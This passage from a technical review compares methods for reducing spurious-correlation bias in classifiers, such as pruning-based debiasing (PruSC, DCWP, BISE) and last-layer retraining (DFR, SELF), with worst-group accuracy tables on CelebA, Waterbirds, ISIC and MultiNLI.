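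The subset accounts for most of the improvement. Finetuning the dense network on it adds 28.7 points to the ERM result, and also using PruSC's mask adds another 10.7. The gain from the mask is similar to that in DCWP's ablation on Colored MNIST, where the mask added 11.59 points to reweighted finetuning. Neither ablation includes controls that give the dense network extra training or use a random mask of the same size, so some of the 10.7 points may not depend on which weights the mask removed.

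The subnetwork may have scored low before finetuning because it still relied on gender, or because pruning had damaged its predictions in some other way, for example by making the batch normalization statistics outdated, as with BISE. Training a new linear classifier on the frozen features would again help distinguish these causes.

The subnetwork whose mask was learned without the contrastive loss scores 37.1 points below the dense network finetuned on the same images. One possible reason is that this mask search had already fitted the subset with cross-entropy, leaving little loss for finetuning to correct. Another is that the search deleted features the worst group needed. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations.

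Adding the contrastive loss to finetuning also hurts, with or without a mask. Le and colleagues suggest that the subset is too small for a network to learn to classify and rearrange its representations at the same time, and that finetuning after pruning should only adjust the sizes of the surviving weights. The choice of negatives probably contributes. Clusters are about 97% pure in hair colour, so nearly all of an anchor's negatives belong to its own class, and pushing them away works against classification. Mask training can reduce this loss only by deleting weights, while finetuning can change every surviving weight. By contrast, DCWP's alignment loss, which pulls mined examples towards their own class, improved finetuning.

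### Why cross-entropy need not restore the bias

Cross-entropy strengthens a cue only as far as it helps predict the labels in the finetuning data. In the two-feature illustration, a cue that was right 80% of the time no longer outweighed a core feature that was right 90% of the time. A CelebA subset in which gender is right about 64% of the time would be well below that 80% level. Ordinary cross-entropy was a poor choice for DCWP because Park and colleagues applied it to the original biased data.

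*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) tests the same principle with group labels and no pruning. Large networks trained with an ordinary loss on a group-balanced subset reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, using 3.4% of the training data. Increasing network size improved worst-group accuracy when training on the subset, but reduced it when training on all the data with a reweighted loss. In a balanced subset, images that contradict the spurious cue are as common as images that match it, so a network can no longer easily fit the data by relying on the cue and memorizing the exceptions.

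Discarding data can help even if a network doesn't memorize anything. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error than ERM when the data distribution has tails, as a normal distribution does, but makes no difference when it has no tails, as with a uniform distribution. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the decision boundary into the small group's region. Subsampling removes this imbalance by making the groups equal in size.

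Neither result explains why PruSC more than doubled worst-group accuracy on ISIC. The ISIC training set contains no malignant case with a coloured patch, so no subset of it can break the link between patches and benign lesions. Calling every patched lesion benign and every other lesion malignant would be right about 73% of the time on a random class-balanced sample, so using patches still lowers the cross-entropy loss. The test images of malignant lesions with patches are artificial, because Le and colleagues had to add the patches.

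The mask probably accounts for much of the gain, since retraining only the last layer on the same subset reached 48.8%, far below PruSC's 75.1%. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), by the same researchers, repeated the ISIC experiment with a ResNet-18. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 73%, which confirms the ISIC result on another network but is not an independent replication. The *neuron spurious score*, a measure of how strongly neurons depend on the cue, fell from 0.40 to 0.18, so PruSC seems to have changed the features themselves. The paper also found that cue and core features partly share neurons, which limits how cleanly any mask can separate them.

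### Several cues at once

PruSC doesn't use labels for any cue, so it could in principle correct for several at once. Le and colleagues measured the worst-group accuracy of the networks trained to recognize blond hair, grouping the images by each of seven attributes in turn. Group DRO was trained with labels for gender only.

| Attribute | ERM | DCWP | PruSC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 50.2% | 75.9% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
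| No beard | 37.5% | 78.1% | 89.6% | 85.9% |
| Heavy makeup | 79.6% | 76.9% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Lipstick | 79.4% | 76.9% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Young | 87.5% | 83.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Pale skin | 83.5% | 79.2% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Big nose | 85.8% | 81.3% | 89.4% | 89.2% |

PruSC beats ERM on six of the seven attributes, while DCWP improves only the two with the largest initial errors. But beards, makeup and lipstick are closely tied to gender, so correcting for gender also corrects for much of the rest. Group DRO's results show this, since it did about as well as PruSC on most attributes without labels for them. The table is therefore weaker evidence about independent cues than Multi-Color MNIST, on which PruSC has no reported result.

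Age is the exception, with PruSC reaching 81.4% accuracy on older people without blond hair, compared with 90.9% for ERM. Grey hair may be part of the reason, because a network that now predicts "blond" more often could easily misclassify it as blond.

### When the clusters miss the cue

If every cluster contained a typical mixture of groups, drawing evenly from the clusters would be little better than drawing a random class-balanced sample. On this CelebA training set, gender would still be 96% predictive, and training with cross-entropy would favor keeping or restoring the bias. Le and colleagues saw signs of this with fewer than eight clusters, when purity was lower and worst-group accuracy was unstable and generally low. Worst-group accuracy was fairly stable with eight or more clusters.

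Clusters could also follow a useful feature, such as a bird's species. The contrastive loss would then push apart birds of the same species and favor masks that delete features needed to recognize them. A third problem arises if a network has memorized its training set so thoroughly that bias-conflicting images sit among the other images of their class. The bias-conflicting images would no longer count as hard cases, and only the even draws could bring them into the subset.

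Other signals may work where clusters fail. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies likely exceptions by their sensitivity to perturbation in a fully trained network, again without group labels. Using these examples to rebalance a second round of training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The method does not prune, but the examples it selects could replace PruSC's hard cases.

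Without group labels, it is harder to choose how much to prune. On CelebA, average accuracy barely changed until PruSC had removed about 70% of the weights, while worst-group accuracy varied much more and was best at 40% to 50%. Beyond 70%, both fell. Average accuracy alone would therefore show little difference between a good pruning ratio and a bad one. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, likewise found that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. PruSC's default of pruning about half the weights worked on these three datasets, but on a new dataset even a few labelled exceptions in the validation data would be valuable for checking it.

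## Retraining only the last layer on a group-balanced set: deep feature reweighting

PruSC finetunes all the weights that survive pruning, on a subset that may still be biased. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues developed for unpruned networks, trains only the final linear classifier, on data in which the cue is unrelated to the label. It relies on the claim that a network trained with ERM on biased data already contains the core features, and that the bias lies mainly in the weight the last layer gives to the cue. If this also holds for pruned networks, the earlier layers can stay frozen, which avoids the risk of them relearning the cue.

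### The procedure

DFR starts from a network trained with ERM on biased data, which requires no group labels. The rest takes four steps:

1. Pass a group-labelled validation set through the network and save the inputs to the last layer. In a ResNet-50, these are 2,048 numbers (features) per image.
2. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
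3. Rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, discard the old last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the regression minimizes

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·z_i + b))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|,

where z_i holds the features of example i, y_i is its label, and w and b are the new weights and intercept. The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Its strength λ is the only setting that needs tuning.

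*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists 133 images in the smallest validation group of Waterbirds and 182 in that of CelebA, so the balanced sets have only 532 and 728 images. Because there are more features than images, many classifiers fit the data perfectly, and removing the penalty lowers worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

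Averaging helps most on CelebA, where one draw gives about 85% and the average of three gives 88.6%. Every draw contains the same 182 blond men but a different 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women, so averaging uses more of the data.

### Accuracy on the benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never", which is most common in contradictions.

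| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR comes close to group DRO or slightly beats it, although group DRO needs a group label for every training example. The quality of the starting network makes little difference. One Waterbirds network with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% reached 88.0% after retraining.

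Retraining more layers did not help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% when only the last layer was reset and retrained on the balanced validation data, 87.2% for the last two layers, 83.0% for the last block of layers and 77.8% for the whole network. On Waterbirds, retraining the whole network gave only 35.6%, because a few hundred images are far too few to learn image features from scratch.

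A fairer test of full finetuning started from ImageNet weights and updated all of them on the balanced set, without training on the biased data. The resulting model reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on both. Neither experiment finetunes all the weights of the biased network on the balanced set, which would be the closest comparison for a debiased subnetwork.

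The balancing method also matters. If the new classifier trains on the whole CelebA validation set and samples each group equally often, worst-group accuracy is 67.7%, about 20 points below DFR. The ℓ1 penalty can explain only a small part of this gap, since DFR still reaches 86.0% without it. Hill and colleagues likewise found that on CelebA, discarding examples from the larger groups consistently worked better than repeating or upweighting examples from the smaller ones.

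### Do biased networks contain the core features?

The grey-background test on Waterbirds suggested that biased networks had learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues then reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.4% on ordinary images to 93.1% when they removed the birds. Networks evidently learn both features, whichever one is the target.

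They also found that the last layer's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and for the background alone. Changing only the last layer can work well in such a network because the bird and the background contribute almost separately to the output.

Retraining the last layer recovered high accuracy on a coloured digit dataset with five classes and five colours, even for networks that had misclassified every example in their worst group.

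| Share of training digits in their class's usual colour | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The last row is weak evidence that the network learned the core feature, since ERM does not push a network to use digit shape when colour predicts the class perfectly. A network can also have generally useful features that training on the cue did not destroy. The researchers checked for this on their images of a simple digit above a harder picture. They trained a network on the simple digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to recognize the harder pictures. Accuracy was 92.5% when the harder pictures were other digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Networks trained on the combined images beat these figures as long as the correlation was below 100%, so they had learned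 something specific to the harder pictures. With a perfect correlation, they had a clear advantage only for the digits.

Pretraining supplies many of the core features on Waterbirds. DFR reached 88.7% on that dataset using an ImageNet network never trained on Waterbirds, but only 53.9% using a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch. On CelebA, which has far more training images, the corresponding figures were 73.1% and 85.0%. The claim that ERM learns the core features therefore has better support on CelebA, while on Waterbirds it mostly means that ERM doesn't erase the features learned in pretraining.

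### Held-out data and data the network has seen

The new last layer should be trained on examples that were not used during ERM. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three sources for the balanced set and obtained the following worst-group accuracies.

| Balanced set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
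| Training data, with the rare groups left out of ERM | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

The size of the balanced set does not explain the gap on CelebA. The training set has 1,387 blond men, enough for a balanced set of 5,548 images, yet retraining on the 728 validation images gave an accuracy 7.6 points higher.

The explanation is that the features of rare training examples are unrepresentative. A network that has fitted its few blond men may produce features that clearly mark them as blond, perhaps from details of the individual photographs. The new classifier can then classify these men easily, so training on them does little to reduce its weight on gender. Blond men outside the training set lack those memorized details, so the classifier misclassifies more of them. Plots of the Waterbirds features are consistent with this explanation. The rare groups' training examples lay apart from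 their test examples, whereas the validation and test groups overlapped.

The bottom row of the table gives stronger evidence. Leaving blond men out of ERM made the first network much more biased, with a worst-group accuracy of 21.7%. But retraining its last layer with the held-out blond men raised that to 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the blond men had already been used in ERM. The non-blond people and blond women in the balanced set had already been used in ERM, so it seems to be enough for the rare examples to be new.

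DCWP, BISE and PruSC all finetune on data from the original training set, so their subnetworks may gain less from bias-conflicting images than they would from new ones. Pruning might reduce this problem by disturbing the memorized details, but none of the three studies compares finetuning on seen and unseen images.

### Why balance is necessary

Earlier work had reported gains from retraining the last layer on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean that retraining by itself reduces bias. Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of training examples in a class shrink towards a single point while those of new examples do not. But their measure of collapse stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

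They then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1 for ERM and for retraining, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the held-out set was worse balanced. The result was usually close to that of a network trained with the held-out set's ratio from the start. Some of the earlier gains came from the better-balanced Waterbirds validation data.

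Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1, so perfect balance is not always best. It is still a reasonable default when nothing better is known.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) measured how retraining changed the last-layer weights in networks whose neurons separated into a core and a spurious subnetwork. In one setting, the weights on the core subnetwork were 1.58 times as large as those on the spurious one before retraining. Retraining on biased data raised the ratio to 3.56, and retraining on balanced data raised it to 57. Balanced data therefore nearly disconnected the spurious subnetwork but left its neurons in place.

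### The objection from medical images

Some networks separate the two kinds of features less neatly. Before developing PruSC, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on ISIC skin lesion images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained a ResNet-50 on 14,445 benign and 1,914 malignant cases, then retrained its last layer on 240 validation images, 60 from each group. As in their later tests of PruSC, they had to paste coloured patches onto malignant images, 60 for validation and 479 for testing.

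| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where ERM did worst, and report that its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

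They then examined what the retrained network used. On average, DFR had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Even so, maps of the image regions that contributed most to the prediction sometimes highlighted the patch.

The maps for single neurons suggested a reason. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch or to irrelevant regions, and DFR could keep the first kind and remove the second. But a third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A linear classifier can only reweight such a neuron as a whole, so it must keep some of the patch signal or lose some of the lesion signal.

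Linear classifiers do have this limitation, but the evidence that it affected the predictions is weaker. The maps cover a few example images, and the researchers acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate and that results on ISIC may not carry over to other datasets.

The group accuracies do not show the original shortcut either. A network that used patches as evidence for "benign" should do worse on malignant lesions with patches, yet the retrained network was almost 13 points more accurate on them than on malignant lesions without patches. The ERM network was equally accurate on both groups, which suggests that the pasted patches did not trigger the shortcut. Since only malignant images had pasted patches, the retrained classifier may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. Settling this would require malignant images with real patches.

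In their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues discuss several later studies of DFR but do not respond to this objection. They do concede that better training could improve the features ERM learns.

### When the features themselves are the problem

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out when ERM learns core features well enough for last-layer retraining. They analyse a two-layer linear network. In their model, *core noise* (η_core) is variation in the label that the core features cannot predict, such as labelling errors, and *spurious noise* (η_spu) is variation in the cue that is unrelated to the label. The lowest training loss comes from giving the core features a share

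α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the total weight and the cue the rest. If the core noise is half the spurious noise, α is 0.8. If it is twice the spurious noise, α is only 0.2, and the last layer would have to multiply its input by five to restore the core signal to full strength. This would also amplify whatever the same neurons carry from the cue, which is pure noise once the correlation is gone.

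When η_core < η_spu, the error after retraining is at most (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the best possible error, given enough training. When η_core > η_spu, the error is at least

1 + c · η_core² / (2η_spu²)

times the best possible one, where c is a constant of at most 1 that depends on the data and the learned features.

To test the theory, Ye and colleagues flipped a share of the labels in Waterbirds, where the background is wrong for 5% of the training images. As this core noise rose from 0% to 10%, accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds after retraining fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. ERM on Waterbirds improved on the original ImageNet features by 1.8 points with no added noise, but made them 5.5 points worse at 10% noise. The harm began at about 6%, just above the 5% noise in the background cue.

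The retraining labels were noisy too, but they were not the main cause. A classifier trained on features extracted without labels from the ImageNet network scored 93.2% with no added noise and 93.1% with 10% noise, so ERM must have damaged the features. When the researchers froze a quarter of the features before ERM, using a method that ignores labels, accuracy with 10% noise was 92.4%.

The theory is only a rough guide to deep classifiers, but it suggests that last-layer retraining becomes riskier as the alignment rate approaches 1. At ρ = 0.999, the cue is wrong for one training example in a thousand, so even a few labelling errors or unrecognizable digits could make the cue more reliable than the digit itself.

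The last hidden layer may also lack information that earlier layers contain. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that features from earlier layers are often far more useful when the data distribution changes. Classifiers trained on earlier layers without data from the new distribution often did about as well as last-layer retraining that used such data.

Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on texture bias. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, so Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one on images with altered textures. On pictures in which texture and shape disagree, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training all the layers on the altered images gave a share of 81.4%.

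The linear classifier adds a preference of its own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a penalty on squared weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot. If v_j is the effect of direction j on the output, measured per standard deviation, and λ_j is the variance in that direction, the penalty is proportional to

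Σ_j v_j² / λ_j.

A background signal with 25 times the variance of the shape signal therefore incurs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty for the same effect. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance. It raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on Waterbirds features by 13.5 points without any group labels. Combined with DFR, whitening clearly helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI, probably because balanced data already remove most of the reliance on high-variance signals.

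### Applying the method to a pruned network

No published study seems to retrain only the last layer of a subnetwork whose earlier layers were pruned to remove a bias. The closest method is *NeuronTune* (2025), which suppresses neurons just before the last layer. Holstege and colleagues describe it as removing neurons with high values on misclassified validation examples, then fitting a new linear classifier to the rest. DFR's ℓ1 penalty has a similar effect, since a neuron with zero weight no longer influences the prediction. Neither changes the earlier layers, so what follows about masks such as those of FFW, BISE or PruSC is inference.

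Last-layer retraining keeps the features fixed, so it can't restore cue information that pruning removed. It can still use any that remains, and a linear classifier could predict the background colour from the features of BISE's subnetwork with 82.1% accuracy. The data for the new last layer therefore still need to be balanced.

The two-feature illustration gives a rough idea of the danger if they are not. Suppose a new classifier trains on BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99, with digit features that are right 96.1% of the time and a colour signal that is readable 82.1% of the time. The colour signal would point to the correct digit in about 81% of training images. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the weights would be about 5.4 for shape and 3.7 for colour. Shape would usually win when the two disagree, but colour could decide the prediction for unclear digits. The real effect could be larger,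 because the calculation assumes that the two signals make independent errors and that the features are as informative for new images as for seen ones.

Whitening may be a poor choice after pruning. If the mask has reduced the colour signal to a low-variance direction, whitening would enlarge that signal again. On a large balanced set this would do little harm, but in a few hundred images the colour may predict the label slightly by chance.

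Last-layer retraining cannot recover core features that pruning deleted, so it can test whether PruSC's CelebA subnetwork kept them. The subnetwork's worst-group accuracy was 43.7% before finetuning and 89.6% after. If retraining only the last layer on balanced held-out images raised accuracy close to 89.6%, that would mean the features had survived pruning and finetuning all the weights was unnecessary. A much lower score would mean that finetuning had repaired or rebuilt features in the earlier layers. Anyone running this test should refresh the batch normalization statistics first, because rescaling the final features cannot undo distortions from earlier layers.

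Pruning could help most with neurons that mix core and spurious features. A mask on individual weights can cut a neuron's input from the patch and keep its input from the lesion, which a new last layer cannot do. A mask on whole neurons, like BISE's, also can't separate the two signals within a neuron, but it can act on earlier layers, where they may still be separate.

Ideally, the mask and the last layer should be trained on different held-out images. A search that chooses among millions of weights can fit a few hundred images closely, as FFW might have done with its 437 CelebA photographs. The subnetwork would then already be fitted to the rare-group images, and a last layer trained on the same images could have the same problem that DFR has with training data.

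## How many group labels the finetuning set needs

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels to build its retraining set, while a class-balanced set needs only class labels, which most datasets already have. Two studies measured how much accuracy drops when the retraining set is balanced by class instead of by group, and their results at first seem to conflict.

### The two results

Le and colleagues compared the two kinds of set while testing PruSC. For the class-balanced version, they retrained the last layer on PruSC's clustered subset of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

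| Dataset | ERM | Group-balanced set | Class-balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 77.7% | 48.8% |
| Waterbirds (earlier version of the paper) | 63.3% | 85.6% | 74.6% |

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) got much better results with class labels alone. They retrained the last layer on half of the validation set and varied only how they sampled from it.

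| Sampling | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the data come | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes equally often | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Groups equally often | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average, class balance gave 94% of the accuracy of group balance, but on CelebA it was 13 points less accurate, so the two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. The Waterbirds score is high because the validation set's backgrounds are already balanced within each class, so sampling the classes equally also balances the groups. When LaBonte and colleagues instead held out part of the biased training set, the best of four splits gave 77.4%, close to Le and colleagues' 74.6%.

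The ISIC training set has no malignant lesions with patches, so the class-balanced subset had none either, while the group-balanced set had 60 artificial ones. The 29-point gap is therefore due more to the missing group than to missing group labels.

### Seen images, rare images and regularization

Le and colleagues drew their group-balanced CelebA set from validation data and their class-balanced set from training data, so their comparison varied both the type of balancing and the data source. LaBonte and colleagues tested the data source separately for class-balanced sets, and Kirichenko and colleagues did so for group-balanced sets.

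| CelebA | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Images already used in training | 66.9% | 80.7% |
| Held-out images | 73.0% | 88.3% |

Using held-out images adds six to eight points, and balancing the groups adds 14 or 15. Together they add 21.4 points, close to the 20.6 that Le and colleagues lost. About a third of that loss probably comes from reusing training images and would remain even with perfect group labels. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different training procedures, and because Le and colleagues' CelebA training set is more biased than the usual one.

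The starting networks may also have differed. Le and colleagues' CelebA result for DFR matches the one Kirichenko and colleagues published, including the average accuracy and both standard deviations. If Le and colleagues copied it, the group-balanced and class-balanced results come from different networks. With a ResNet-18, for which they report detailed group accuracies, DFR reached 84.9% and the class-balanced version reached 79.5%, a gap of only 5.4 points.

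LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of rare-group examples. They started with a group-balanced set (92 images per group for CelebA) and replaced some of the rare-group images with common-group images of the same class, keeping the set the same size.

| Rare-group images kept | Blond men in the CelebA set | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
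| 12.5% | 12 | 72.0% | 63.1% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7% | 83.2% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 92 | 88.7% | 90.4% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

On CelebA, where ERM scored 44.1%, 23 images of blond men were enough for three quarters of the total gain over ERM. On Waterbirds, sets with fewer than ten rare images did worse than ERM, which scored 72.4%. On the two text datasets, the number of rare examples made almost no difference.

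The 12.5% row is a useful comparison for PruSC's subset because men make up about 6% of its blond people, nearly the same share as in a random class-balanced sample of Le and colleagues' training set. Le and colleagues' 67.7% is a little below the row's 72.0%, as expected with images the network had already seen. Either the clusters added few blond men, or the extra blond men did little to improve the last layer.

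Regularization explains little of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned an ℓ1 penalty, while LaBonte and colleagues used a fixed penalty on squared weights and still reached 87.0% to 88.1% with group-balanced data. However, neither study varied the penalty on a class-balanced set.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues later found a more mundane reason why class-balanced retraining had worked. The earlier study had balanced the classes in ERM by sampling the rare class more often, which can work badly when the whole network is trained on CelebA or CivilComments. Class-balanced retraining then raised the network to the level of the best class-balanced ERM. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, ERM did better than any version of retraining without group labels.

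### SELF and related selection methods

*Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF) is LaBonte and colleagues' attempt to close the remaining gap on CelebA and MultiNLI. The version that did best overall compares the finished ERM network with an earlier snapshot from the same training run:

1. Run both versions on held-out examples, which need no labels yet, and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
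2. Select the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest difference. CelebA has 9,934 held-out images to choose from.
3. Obtain class labels for the selected examples only.
4. Finetune the last layer on them with the classes balanced, starting from its existing weights to reduce overfitting.

Disagreement between two versions of the model can reveal bias-conflicting examples. Suppose one version weights the core feature 0.3 and the cue 0.7, and the other weights them 0.6 and 0.4. If both features point to the correct class with strength 1, both versions output 1.0. If the cue points to the wrong class instead, the outputs are −0.4 and 0.2, so the versions predict different classes.

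LaBonte and colleagues prove a general form of this for two examples with equally strong features. The conflicting example produces more disagreement than the aligned one, and the difference is proportional to

min(|φ_core|, |φ_cue|) · |β₁ − β₂|,

where φ_core and φ_cue are the strengths of the two features and β₁ and β₂ are the versions' weights on the cue. It does not matter which version relies more on the cue. The proof assumes that the two versions have the same features and differ only in the last layer, which is less certain for an early snapshot.

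Methods that use the mistakes of an early snapshot, such as Just Train Twice, need that snapshot to be more biased than the final model. This condition fails on CivilComments, because worst-group accuracy falls during training. LaBonte and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the finetuning examples.

| Examples used to finetune the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
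|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss in the finished network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Highest loss in the snapshot | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement when random last-layer inputs are dropped | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Disagreement with the snapshot | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Selecting examples by disagreement with the snapshot comes within about three points of group-balanced retraining on every dataset. But it beats random selection by only 2.5 points on average, and random selection on CelebA varied by 6.4 points between runs. Random selection also achieves most of the improvement over class-balanced retraining on CelebA (73.7%).

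Better group balance does not explain the CelebA result either. Only about 2% of the images selected by disagreement showed blond men, compared with 1% of the held-out data. Selecting the images on which the finished network had the highest loss raised the share to 25%, which is perfect balance, yet accuracy was no higher. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that high-loss examples are the hardest or noisiest ones, while those selected by disagreement are uncertain ones. After finetuning on the high-loss examples, the network still classified only 25% of them correctly on CelebA and under 1% on the text datasets. Fitting these examples would require changing the features, which finetuning a whole subnetwork could do, though perhaps by memorizing the examples.

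Tuning may account for part of SELF's advantage. LaBonte and colleagues tried three set sizes, three learning rates and three snapshots for SELF, then chose among them using group-labelled validation data. Their class-balanced retraining used fixed settings and no group labels.

Two related methods weight all the held-out examples instead of selecting a few. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), gives an example a weight proportional to

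exp(−γp̂) / (number of examples in its class),

where p̂ is the ERM network's probability for the correct class. At γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class with p̂ = 0.9. At γ = 0, the method reduces to class balancing.

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) present RAD-UW, which first trains a linear classifier with an ℓ1 penalty strong enough to make it rely mainly on the cue. RAD-UW then gives extra weight to the examples this classifier gets wrong. Regularization matters much more in RAD-UW than in DFR. Replacing the ℓ1 penalty in the first step with an ℓ2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments.

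### Three uses of group labels

Researchers can use group labels to build the finetuning set, weight the loss, or choose settings such as the learning rate and stopping point. Authors often describe a method as free of group labels when it uses them only to choose settings.

| Method | Building the set | Weighting the loss | Choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group DRO | No | Yes | Yes |
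| BISE | No | Yes | Yes, through an unbiased validation set |
| Just Train Twice, SELF, AFR, RAD-UW | No | No | Yes |
| PruSC | No | No | No, according to its authors |
| Class-balanced retraining with fixed settings | No | No | No |

The third use has a large effect. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), tuning for average accuracy makes worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA "plummet" for that method and two others that train without group labels. This happens on CelebA because blond men are only about 0.9% of the validation data, so raising accuracy on them from 50% to 90% adds less than 0.4 points to the average. A tiny drop in accuracy on non-blond people would cancel that gain.

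Published comparisons usually hide this dependence. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that use no group labels in training. This treats the methods equally, but it does not show how they would perform for someone without such labels. Even PruSC may depend on group labels, because Le and colleagues prune about half of the weights, close to the ratio that gave the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and finding that ratio requires group labels.

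Choosing settings may require far fewer group labels than training does. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF remains robust with 1% of the group labels in the validation data, which is six images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. But a random 99 CelebA images would include only about one blond man, too few to rank models by their accuracy on blond men. This suggests that SELF is not very sensitive to its settings, and the result may not carry over to other methods.

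Even the usual amount of validation data gives a noisy ranking of settings. Half of the CelebA validation set has 91 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on them has a standard error of 3.7 points. With many settings to compare, one is likely to do well on these men by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that a method with many configurations had this problem. A method with fewer was much less likely to select a model that fit the few rare validation examples by chance but still relied on the cue.

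Group labels can be used for training as well as tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues tune DFR's penalty on half of the validation set, then retrain on all of it with the chosen value. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) applies group DRO to only the last layer and reports results competitive with full group DRO, using a fraction of the group labels.

### Wrong labels

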